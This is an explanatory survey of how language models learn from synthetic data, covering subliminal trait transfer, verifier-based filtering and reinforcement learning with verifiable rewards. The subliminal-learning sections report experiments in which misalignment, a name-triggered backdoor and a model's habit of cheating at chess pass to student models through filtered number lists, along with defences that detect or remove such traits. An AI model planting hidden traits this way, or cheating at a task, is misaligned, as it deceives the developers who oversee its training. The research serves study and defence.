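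The checked answers add little to what the student knows about the world, but they show which questions it can answer, which is the information it needs to be honest about them. The same set would work badly for a different student. A more knowledgeable one would learn to decline questions it could answer, and a less knowledgeable one would learn to answer questions as if it knew the answers when it didn't.

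### A love of owls in lists of numbers

A teacher can also pass on traits that no reader would find in its answers. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. In their main experiment, the teacher and the student were both GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The experimenters told the teacher to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers until it had produced 30,000 answers. They threw out those that broke the required format, between 23% and 38% depending on which animal or tree the teacher was told to love, and kept 10,000 of the rest, which contained only digits, spaces and basic punctuation.

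They fine-tuned the student on these lists, without the instruction, and then asked it for its favourite animal in 50 different ways. It chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The nine other students, whose teachers had been told to love one of four other animals or five kinds of tree, also shifted towards their teachers' favourites. Numbers from a teacher with no instruction, or one told to love something else, had no such effect.

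Misalignment also transferred. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned the larger GPT-4.1 on computer code with security holes, which is known to make a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then had this model write lists of numbers and removed any list that contained one of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time. The original model never did, and students of two harmless teachers did so less than 1% of the time. In another test, the malicious teacher wrote solutions to school maths problems. The researchers discarded the 56% of solutions that were wrong or slightly suspicious, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time. Some of these answers recommended murder, although the solutions it had trained on contained nothing like that.

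The number lists must contain information about the teacher, or no student could have learned from them. The filter removes anything meaningful to a reader, but it leaves the frequencies and order of the numbers, and next-word training teaches the student to reproduce those too. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect.

However, most learners cannot use this information. When the experimenters put the same lists into GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training it on them, its preferences did not change. A model asked to identify the trait from the lists did no better than chance. Students built on a different base model from the teacher's also generally failed to pick up the trait. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other and which, according to an OpenAI developer, started from the same initial weights.

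### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that accounts for this dependence. Let teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small training step, $\varepsilon\,\Delta_T$, towards a goal such as praising owls. The student then takes one step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs whatever, such as number lists. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs for input $x$ respond to small changes in the weights. To first order, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by $\varepsilon J(x)\Delta_T$. If the student minimises the squared difference, its step is proportional to

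$$\Delta_S \;\propto\; \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big]\Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T \;\propto\; \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|J(x)\Delta_T\|^2\big] \ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Unless the product is exactly zero, a small enough step also makes the student better at the teacher's goal. The same holds for the loss that language models normally use. The number lists differ from what the student would have written only because the teacher's weights changed, so training the student to match them tends to move its weights in a similar direction. If the two start from different weights, the derivation no longer holds, because their outputs then differ for many reasons unrelated to owls.

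In one experiment, researchers trained a small teacher network to classify handwritten digits and gave it extra outputs that had no meaning and played no part in its training. They then trained a student only to match those extra outputs on images of random noise. The student still learned to classify digits with high accuracy, provided that it started from the teacher's initial weights. A student with different initial weights learned nothing unless it was first trained to imitate the untrained teacher.

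The theorem covers a much narrower case than the experiments with language models. It assumes one small step on full probabilities, whereas the students took many steps on sampled and filtered text. It doesn't give the size of the effect. It also assumes that training had changed the teacher's weights, but the owl-loving teacher differed from its student only in its instruction. Cloud and colleagues did repeat the animal experiment with fine-tuned teachers and got similar results. They acknowledge that it is still unknown when transfer happens in practice and which traits can transfer. Their prompts were also much simpler than the ones used in commercial projects.

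### How a faint signal builds up

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, a later paper from 2026, examined how an instruction can leave a trace in a model's output. Experimenters can often reproduce the effect of an instruction by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activity. In the paper, students trained on text from a steered teacher always acquired something close to the teacher's vector. Whether they also showed the trait depended on how strongly the vector produced that trait when added directly. This would explain why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't.

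Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured the signal in individual examples. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, they compare how probable a model finds the response with the teacher's hidden instruction $s$ and with several neutral instructions $s_1,\dots,s_K$:

$$G(p,r) = \log P(r\mid s,p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(r\mid s_k,p)$$

When the instructed teacher writes the responses, the expected value of $G$ is an average of KL divergences, so it is positive whenever the instruction changes the output. A single example's $G$ only weakly predicts its immediate effect on the student, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27 across four settings. After 200 training steps on groups of examples with similar $G$, the correlation between a group's average $G$ and the student's drift was 0.77 to 0.85. The correlation is higher for groups because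 small effects in the same direction add up over many examples, while most of the other effects cancel.

Even so, students usually need tens of thousands of examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as a noisy inverse problem: the student must recover the teacher's steering vector from its effects on the text. Some components of the vector barely affect the text, so a little sampling noise can badly distort their estimates. Correcting for how strongly each component affects the text substantially improved the direction recovered from a single training step.

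Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute that the effect is general. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. In their experiments with open models, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. A Qwen model acquired a preference for wolves after training on lists presented with its usual opening instruction. At the best rank, it named wolves 50.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training, but only 12.9% when the test omitted that instruction.

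These results show that the effect is fragile in open language models, and it may be less of a risk for developers who train all the weights. Calling the effect an artifact in general goes too far, though, because the digit classifier showed it without LoRA. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the GPT-4.1 results depend on LoRA. Nief and colleagues also tested only a fraction of the possible combinations of prompts and settings.

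### Neighbouring traits, skills and backdoors

Testing a student only for its teacher's trait can miss much of what it has learned. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite among 30 colours, animals or cities and measured how much the probability of each of the 30 answers rose in the student. In 75.3% of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, often a closely related one. For example, a teacher whose favourite was vermilion made its student much more likely to answer red or scarlet, but hardly more likely than a control student to answer vermilion. The measure favours answers that were improbable to begin with, but the finding persisted when Zhao and Zhong used the final probabilities instead. They studied only teachers and students with the same base model, and their explanations of which traits go together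 rest on correlations.

A favourite colour is also a simple trait that a short instruction can produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, asked whether skills transfer too. They made up a task that no model could know, predicting the four outputs of a small random neural network from its four inputs, and fine-tuned a teacher on 50,000 examples of it. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered everyday requests, and the researchers removed all digits and task-related words.

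The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for this text explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to real examples. A student trained on the sampled words explained none of it because sampling noise had removed the skill, although this student did learn to reply with four numbers, which the untrained model almost never did. A single steering vector could not fully reproduce the first student's skill. A vector optimised for the task did as well as that student on ordinary inputs but much worse on inputs that lay between the whole numbers used in training.

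| What the teacher had | Before training | Student of this teacher | Form of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate letter counting | 27.3% correct | 59.8% correct | Sampled answers to everyday requests |
| Answering in French after a female name | – | 23.5% in French | Probabilities for 90,000 number lists |
| Cheating at a chess game it could not win fairly | 10.9% of games | 58.3% of games | Probabilities for 100,000 number lists |

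The French habit is a simple backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The student never answered in French when the name was male or absent, so it had learned the trigger as well as the behaviour, even though its training lists contained no names or French. A student trained on sampled numbers also learned the backdoor, but it needed 50 times as many lists and peaked at 17.0%.

Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how common it is. The students always fell short of their teachers, and the effect's strength varied a lot with the settings. Some experiments applied LoRA only to certain layers, which is not standard practice. Commercial distillation uses much larger and more varied data, and nobody has tested whether that strengthens or weakens the effect.

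### Detecting and removing a trait

Developers who know which trait they are worried about can watch for it during training. Liu and colleagues track how far a student drifts in the direction of a chosen trait and penalize drift outside a narrow range. In a Qwen model, this cut the rate of malicious responses from 29.5% to 6.4% without reducing accuracy on the number task. Using a different base model for the student also helps. In all six pairings of different models they tried, less of the trait transferred than between copies of the same model.

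An unknown trait is harder to find. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, start from the idea that a teacher's trait leaks into everything it writes, while the skills that its data teach vary from task to task. They fine-tune copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher and record how each copy's weights change. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ here denotes the matrix of variances and covariances between the changes, their estimate of the trait's direction is

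$$\hat u \;\propto\; S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

When directions vary independently, this divides each average by its variance. A skill with an average of 5 and a variance of 4 scores 1.25. A trait with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100, so it dominates the estimate even though it is the smaller part of the change.

Egan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, using teachers that each preferred a particular animal. They estimated the direction from nine of the tasks and removed it from the student trained on the tenth, which suppressed the preference with little effect on the task. To find out what an unknown direction represents, they pushed the weights much further along it, until the student began to mention the animal in reply to unrelated questions.

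The method returns a direction whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues used only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with LoRA at a single rank, and gave the teacher the same instruction for every task. They have not tested traits that appear only under certain conditions. A backdoor like the French one might affect some datasets much more than others, and the estimate would then tend to discard it along with the skills.

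## How selection and checking add information

A student model can learn from a teacher's answers, but it can also gain information from a verifier that only accepts, rejects or scores the student's own answers. Usually, the student writes several answers to each question, the verifier scores them, and developers train the student on the ones with good scores. The student wrote every answer in the resulting data, so any new information must come from the choice of which answers to keep.

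### Counting the bits in a choice

Recording a choice among 1,024 items takes $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits, so a person who picks one of 1,024 samples supplies at most 10 bits. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* puts the figure at just under 10. If the person picks the best sample and no two are equally good, the KL divergence of the chosen answers from the model's usual output is

$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-1}{n}\log_2 e$$

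which is 8.6 bits for $n = 1024$. It would be exactly 10 if the winner always came from the best 1,024th of everything the model can write, but sometimes the whole batch is a little worse than that.

Many verifiers only accept or reject. If a sample from the model's distribution $\pi$ passes with probability $p$, then each acceptable answer has probability $\pi(y)/p$ among the accepted samples, and

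$$D(\pi_{\text{acc}}\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_{y\ \text{accepted}} \frac{\pi(y)}{p}\log_2\frac{\pi(y)/p}{\pi(y)} = \log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

An accepted answer provides 1.7 bits if three in ten answers pass and about 10 bits if one in a thousand does. But if a fraction $p$ of answers pass, getting an accepted one takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so each extra bit doubles the number of attempts. Twenty bits take about a million attempts, and forty take about a trillion.

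Rejections count too. A short note by rjt1990, in *Feeding a Model on its Own Outputs*, defines the value of outside information as the average KL divergence it produces. For a verifier that accepts or rejects, this average is

$$p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the answers pass. At one in a thousand, it is only 0.011 bits per check.

These figures measure how far the verdicts move the model's output, regardless of what the verdicts are based on. Always picking the longest of 1,024 samples moves it as far as always picking the most accurate one.

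### The bound with an outside signal

To count only information about the task, Li and colleagues add a variable to the data processing inequality. Their outside signal $S$ is anything that affects which outputs training keeps or reinforces, provided that the model's current output distribution does not determine it. A program that runs the model's code is one example, and a judge with fixed criteria is another. The trained model $Z$ now depends on both the data $D$ and the signal, so the inequality applies to the pair:

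$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D,S) = I(X;D) + I(X;S\mid D)$$

The last term is what the signal adds about the source $X$ for someone who already has the data. In repeated training, the same argument gives

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S\mid Z_t)$$

Without a signal, the last term is zero, which leaves the earlier inequality for closed loops. Li and colleagues call a loop open if this term is positive, and argue that synthetic data can increase a model's information about the task only in an open loop.

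In the example of the coin from the bag, ten flips left 0.24 bits of uncertainty about the type of coin. Suppose a friend who knows the type accepts or rejects simulated records. The friend's verdicts on a million records might take a million bits to write down, but they can add at most 0.24 bits of information about the coin's type.

The bound is only an upper limit, and a model may not learn everything the signal provides. Li and colleagues also stress that random sampling adds no information about the task. It supplies the variety a verifier needs to make a selection.

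The signal also has to stay independent of the learner. If a judge trains on its own verdicts, the system is again learning only from its own output. Li and colleagues cite a system from Anthropic in which one agent proposes work and a separate, fixed evaluator judges it. This system did much better than a single agent doing both jobs. The result fits their theory, although separating the two jobs could help for other reasons.

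Random errors in the signal seem to do less harm than consistent ones. In one of their own projects, Li and colleagues had a language model score 1,000 answers against lists of requirements, 16 times each. It reached the same verdict on every requirement all 16 times for only 24% of the answers. Training with its scores as the reward still improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, because random disagreements tend to cancel over many updates, while a steady bias adds up.

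### Keeping correct answers as a form of reinforcement learning

Training on accepted answers looks like ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but it moves the weights in the direction that reinforcement learning would. Let the reward $r$ be 1 for an accepted answer and 0 otherwise, so that the average reward is $p$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{acc}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

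The expression on the right is $p$ times the update for fine-tuning on accepted answers. The zero reward simply deletes the rejected ones.

*STaR* (2022) pointed out that its method resembles reinforcement learning. A model writes out its reasoning for each question, and developers keep the reasoning that led to a correct answer and train the original model on it. The cycle then repeats. The match with reinforcement learning is only approximate, because STaR uses the model's most likely answer instead of random samples and takes several training steps on each batch.

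Subtracting a baseline from the reward, so that wrong answers count against the model, does not change the average direction of the update either, because the baseline multiplies the average update from unselected samples, which is zero. So for one question and one small step, penalizing wrong answers has the same average effect as ignoring them, apart from its size. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) treats fine-tuning on correct answers as an approximation to reinforcement learning in general, assuming that right and wrong solutions produce equal and opposite updates where they differ.

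Over a whole training run, reinforcement learning and rejection-sampling fine-tuning can give very different results. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared them on a counting task, using a 4-billion-parameter model and the same questions and checker for both. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning sampled 192 answers per question from the original model and trained on the correct ones.

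The original model scored 67.3% on 300 new problems. After training on 73 questions that it sometimes solved, it scored 66.9% with fine-tuning on correct answers and 77.8% with GRPO. Fine-tuning in three rounds, with new samples from the latest model each time, raised the fine-tuning score to 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the gap with GRPO. GRPO also led by 8 to 9 points on two other sets of questions. Chaudhry tried nine settings for fine-tuning on each set of questions and only one for GRPO, so poorly chosen fine-tuning settings are unlikely to explain GRPO's lead.

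How each method weights questions probably explains some of the rest. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation turns the average GRPO update into $\nabla_\theta\, p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This multiplies the gradient by 10 for a question the model solves 1% of the time, but by only 2 for one it solves half the time. Fine-tuning on every accepted answer gives hard questions no such extra weight. When a third of Chaudhry's questions were hard, they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers. GRPO also drew new samples at each of its 300 steps and learned from failures, which affects the result when samples are few. The experiment does not separate these causes, and it covers only one artificial task.

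Chaudhry also replaced the correctness reward with a coin flip. With the same questions and settings, accuracy fell to 47.7%, compared with 78.7% for the correctness reward. A reward for stating an answer in the right format, correct or not, gave 63.7%. These are single runs, but the differences are large, and only the information in the reward changed.

### Coverage and recognition

In a blog post about how generated data can help at all, the researcher Davis Blalock compares filtering to rejection sampling, a standard statistical method for drawing samples from one distribution with the help of another. Let $q$ be the target distribution and $M$ the largest value of $q(y)/\pi(y)$. If each sample $y$ from the generator passes with probability

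$$\frac{q(y)}{M\,\pi(y)}$$

then the accepted samples follow the target exactly, and a share $1/M$ of all samples passes. For example, a model that gives heads a 90% probability can supply data for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The ratio is 0.83 for heads and 2.5 for tails, so $M$ is 2.5. Accepting every tail and one third of the heads leaves 75% heads, and 40% of the flips pass.

The method works only if the generator sometimes produces everything the target contains. If the model in the example never produced tails, no filter could add them. The filter must also recognise the target, so whoever set it had to know that the real coin lands heads 75% of the time.

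Blalock predicts from this that a very weak generator will be too inefficient no matter how good the filter is, that a better filter should produce a better student, and that filtering should matter less as the generator gets closer to the target. Code and mathematical proofs should be the easiest cases, because a program can test them. Blalock cites a project in which a model wrote programming puzzles and solutions for its own training, and solved many more puzzles after training only on solutions that worked.

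According to Blalock, developers who meet both conditions can generate infinite data from the target, and the data processing inequality does not limit them. The number of samples is unlimited, but together they cannot contain more information about the target than the generator and the filter combined. For this reason, a commenter on Blalock's post expected the gains from repeating such a process to shrink as the student learns the information the filters provide.

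A filter that only tests correctness also falls short of true rejection sampling, because it leaves the proportions among correct answers unchanged. If 95% of a model's correct proofs use induction and 5% use a geometric argument, the accepted proofs will have the same split. Over repeated training, the model can then lose the geometric argument by chance, as a closed loop loses rare categories, because the verifier accepts both methods and doesn't restore the rarer one.

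### Retraining with an imperfect verifier

What happens if the verifier is itself slightly wrong? Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, answer this for linear regression, where a model has to estimate a list of coefficients $\theta^\star$. Their verifier has a rough idea of the coefficients, with a centre $\theta_c$ and a radius $r$, and accepts a data point if

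$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

where $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The model never sees $\theta_c$ or $r$. In each round it generates new points, learns which ones passed, and estimates the coefficients again from those alone.

Filtering can help at first, especially if the model started with little real data, because it makes the estimate less noisy, and this can outweigh the pull towards the verifier's centre, $\theta_c$. In the long run, the estimate converges to $\theta_c$ wherever it started, and the verifier's strictness affects only the speed. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's centre is 10.5 and the model starts at 8. The error falls from 2 to zero as the estimate reaches 10, then rises to 0.5. If the model started at 10.2 instead, its error would only rise, from 0.2 to 0.5.

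Yi and colleagues also trained an image model on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. With a verifier, the model eventually drew digits that looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real pictures, whereas its output deteriorated badly without one. Since the model had seen only 500 real pictures, much of the improvement must have come from the verifier.

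Even a perfect verifier can be used badly. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study a verifier that has access to the true answer and accepts any answer within a tolerance $\delta$ of it. The model's answers contain an error inherited from its original training, plus random noise whose level the developers choose, much like a sampling temperature.

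Suppose the truth is 10, the tolerance is 1, and the model's answers average 12. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the accepted answers average 10.8, because nearly all of them are close to the upper limit of 11. Raising the standard deviation to 2 lowers that average to 10.2, and raising it to 10 lowers it to 10.01. More noise reduces the bias by spreading the accepted answers more evenly across the permitted range. But it can also reduce the share of answers that pass, from 24% at a standard deviation of 2 to 8% at 10, so too much noise makes the result worse again.

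Sheen and Zhou's results fall into four regimes, depending on the relative sizes of the tolerance, the noise and the typical inherited error. The table describes each regime for a model that updates all its coefficients.

| Relative sizes | Effect of checking |
|---|---|
| Tolerance below noise, noise above inherited error | Removes most of the inherited error if enough answers pass |
| Tolerance below noise, noise below inherited error | Helps less, because the answers that pass are mostly to questions the model already handled well |
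| Tolerance above noise but below inherited error | Leaves the inherited error at roughly its original size |
| Tolerance above both | Changes little, because almost everything passes |

In the first regime, the inherited error's contribution to the squared error shrinks by a factor of about $(\delta/\text{noise})^4$, so halving the tolerance cuts it by a factor of about 16. But if developers update only some of the coefficients, tightening the tolerance reduces the error at first and then increases it. The frozen coefficients keep adding error that the check cannot remove, and fewer accepted answers remain to average it out.

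A verifier can accept only correct answers and still do damage if it accepts only part of the target. Qiao and colleagues consider a hospital that generates patient records and keeps those most like its own patients. They show that this kind of selection destroys variety even if the original data stay in the pool. After $t$ rounds, the variance is at most of order $t^{-\psi}$, where $\psi$ is larger when selection is stricter. If $\psi$ were 0.5, this bound would shrink tenfold between round 100 and round 10,000.

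The damage comes partly from keeping a fixed share of the samples. A fixed pass mark has little effect once nearly every sample passes, but keeping the best tenth discards nine tenths of the output in every round, however good the output has become. Qiao and colleagues suggest that several hospitals build a shared reference without exchanging patient records. In their experiments, the shared reference reduced the loss of variety.

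### Is a rule book outside information?

Proof checkers and programs that apply the rules of chess are both short. Li and colleagues count such verifiers as outside signals, which add information to a loop. Finzi and colleagues instead attribute what AlphaZero learned to computation.

The rules of chess can't add much information, as measured by ordinary mutual information. If they take 500 bytes, that is 4,000 bits. Recording whether each of AlphaZero's 44 million games was a win, a loss or a draw takes up to 70 million bits. But the rules and the moves together determine every result, so the results provide no more than about 4,000 bits to someone who has the moves, and none to someone who also has the rules. In the second case, the term $I(X;S\mid D)$ is zero, and the loop is closed according to Li and colleagues' formula.

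AlphaZero still learns from the results because it cannot work them out in advance. When a sample passes with probability $p$, the $\log_2(1/p)$ bits measure surprise relative to the model's own predictions. That surprise can come from facts the model lacks or from calculations it has not done, and in chess almost all of it comes from the calculations.

Finzi and colleagues' description explains why a network can keep learning from millions of games of chess played under a few short rules, and why the network ends up much larger than the rules. It does not explain why the rules have to be the right ones. If a misprint let knights move three squares in a straight line, self-play would produce a strong player of the wrong game, and its games might have just as much epiplexity, or learnable structure. Li and colleagues' description accounts for this case, because in it a signal adds information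 only if it is related to the intended task. Their description also explains why the signal has to stay fixed while the model changes.

A verifier contributes only computation if someone with the learner's data and unlimited time could predict its verdicts, and it brings in new facts if they could not. A proof checker with known rules contributes only computation, but that can still be valuable. Li and colleagues mention LegoNE, a system in which a language model proposes algorithms and a formal checker tests them. It found algorithms with better proven guarantees than any previous human design. A verdict that depends on a laboratory measurement or on what a particular customer likes brings in new facts, because no amount of thinking could predict it.

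### Do verifiable rewards add abilities?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts, usually at maths or programming problems, and scores each one automatically. Since the gain comes mostly from computation, researchers disagree about how far this training can take a model beyond what it could already do. Their main measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

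*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training, mainly on maths but also on code and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, with 128 attempts at each problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before this training than after it.

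Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school maths problems that the original model could solve. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, so the original models were not simply guessing. They conclude that training makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, but that it also loses some others. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

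Several later results are consistent with this. In Chaudhry's experiment, the original model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems within 64 attempts, while the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tracked 60 basic skills in models that work in a computer's command line. Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning mostly stayed rare, and skills that tended to occur together before it still did afterward.

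Bangera and Gupta (2026) take the same side in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, but their figures are less clear. During training, a small model's accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%. The starting figure of 94.5% shows that the model could already solve nearly all the problems, but it also left little room for the test to reveal a large new ability.

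Reinforcement learning can make existing solutions more likely by changing only a small share of tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model whose accuracy on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. They generated answers with the original model but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This affected only about 4% of the tokens but recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the original model start with the word "Alright" alone recovered 35%.

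Zhang and colleagues then tested whether favouring the original model's likelier outputs would have been enough. Sampling from a version of its distribution that gave likely answers more weight brought no consistent gain on the competition problems. Using the original model's first choice at the points of disagreement, after the same opening word, closed only part of the gap. The improvement therefore depended on a small number of choices that the original model would usually not have made, although it could continue from them unaided. The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model alone, which suggests that some of the lost coverage is avoidable.

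The strongest evidence that training can create new abilities comes from artificial tasks. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then rewarded it for reducing a string to the correct single letter. Harder problems needed more steps than the length limit allowed, so the model could solve them only by finding shortcuts that combined several steps.

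On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems within 16 attempts. Because the rules were known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step. They saw the model first get better at single steps and only later combine them into valid shortcuts. With fine-tuning on correct answers, the model improved faster at first, then stalled. It also produced many invalid shortcuts, partly because this method trains the model to copy every step of an answer whose final result is correct, even if some steps are invalid.

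The test was repeated with Qwen3-4B, a much larger language model, on simplifying logic circuits. The trained model was given 40 circuits at each of four difficulty levels and solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them. The starting model rarely succeeded at these levels even in 1,024 attempts. On 7 of 9 circuits, the trained model also correctly used a shortcut it had never needed during training.

Most of the letter problems used in training were easy enough to solve one step at a time, so the small model could earn rewards while it was still discovering shortcuts. Its success also depended on its earlier training data. When that data contained just as many simplifying steps but fewer of them in a row, the model hardly developed any shortcuts.

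A model gets no reward to learn from on a question it never solves, and this may explain much of the disagreement. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Qu taught small models the operations separately, gave some of the models examples that combined the two, and then used reinforcement learning on problems that needed both. The table shows the results for one of the three models, Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

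| Training before reinforcement learning | Pass@1 before → after | Pass@64 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The model in the first row carried out each operation perfectly but never combined them, so it learned nothing. In the second row, reinforcement learning greatly increased the number of problems the model could solve at all. In the third, it mostly made the model more reliable. The same method can appear to add new abilities or only to strengthen existing ones, depending on where the model starts.

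A very small number of successes can be enough. Another of Qu's models, Gemma-3-1B, also failed every test problem before reinforcement learning, but afterwards it scored 47.6% with a single attempt per problem. It had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. A model that fails every test problem may therefore still have some successes for training to build on.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar dependence with chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from chains of two parts to chains of three to five, but only if the model had already seen two-part examples. This appears to conflict with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, whose models learned to combine skills they had only been taught separately. Qu's results suggest the models may have differed in how often they found a combination by chance.

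More of the same training is unlikely to help with problems that a model never solves. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average. They then added worked solutions from a teacher model to about 20 problems at the edge of each model's ability, trained on those first, and repeated the whole process three times. The share rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models. The teacher model provides the first successes, and reinforcement learning then makes them reliable.

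Developers can also reward partial progress. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes work by Sun and colleagues in which this let models learn from problems they had never solved. If a solution needs four steps and a model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting each one right, a reward for the final answer alone would come about once in 100 million attempts. If each correct step were rewarded, the model would get its first reward after about a hundred attempts. Once training had made the first step reliable, the model would get a reward for the second after about a hundred more.

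## What each training signal tells the model to learn

A model gets more information from a reward for each correct step than from a single reward for its final answer. Depending on the training objective, one answer can supply from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits. But the objectives that supply the fewest bits often improve a model fastest, so the content of the information matters as well as the amount.

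### Bits in one answer

In supervised fine-tuning, a target answer $y$ to a question $x$ supplies at most $\log_2(1/p_\theta(y\mid x))$ bits, the surprisal of the whole answer under the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) puts typical surprisal at about 1 bit per token, so a 1,000-token answer supplies at most about 1,000 bits. The model would need all of them to memorise the answer, and it usually retains far fewer.

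In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the learner finds out only whether its own answer passed. As with any accept-or-reject check, if the answer passes with probability $p$, the verdict supplies $h(p) = p\log_2(1/p) + (1-p)\log_2(1/(1-p))$ bits on average. This is never more than 1, however long the answer is. Thinking Machines Lab derives the limit from the data processing inequality. The update $G$ is the direction that makes the attempt more probable, multiplied by the advantage $A$, which is the reward minus the baseline. The direction depends only on the attempt and the current weights, so only $A$ can reveal anything about the unknown rule $R$ that assigns the rewards:

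$$I(G;R\mid\text{history}) \le H(A) \le \log_2 B$$

Here $B$ is the number of values that $A$ can take, which is two for a pass-or-fail reward with a fixed baseline.

A teacher model can also score every token that the learner writes, which is a form of distillation. One common score compares the teacher's probability $q$ for the token with the learner's own:

$$r_t = \log_2\frac{q(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}$$

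If each score is rounded to one of $B$ levels, an answer of $T$ tokens supplies at most $T\log_2 B$ bits. With four levels and 1,000 tokens, the limit is 2,000 bits. The actual amount is much smaller where the two models agree, because the scores there are all close to zero.

| Signal | Limit for one answer | For 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Target answer | The learner's surprise at it | About 1,000 bits |
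| Pass-or-fail reward | $h(p)$ | 1 bit |
| Teacher's score on every token, four levels | $T\log_2 4$ | 2,000 bits |

Thinking Machines Lab applied the one-bit limit to its own experiments on a dataset of competition mathematics. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each give at most 320,000 bits. If the model passed 90% of the time, the limit would be about 150,000 bits. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter (the set of small corrections that LoRA trains) for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters, so it should have ample room to store this information.

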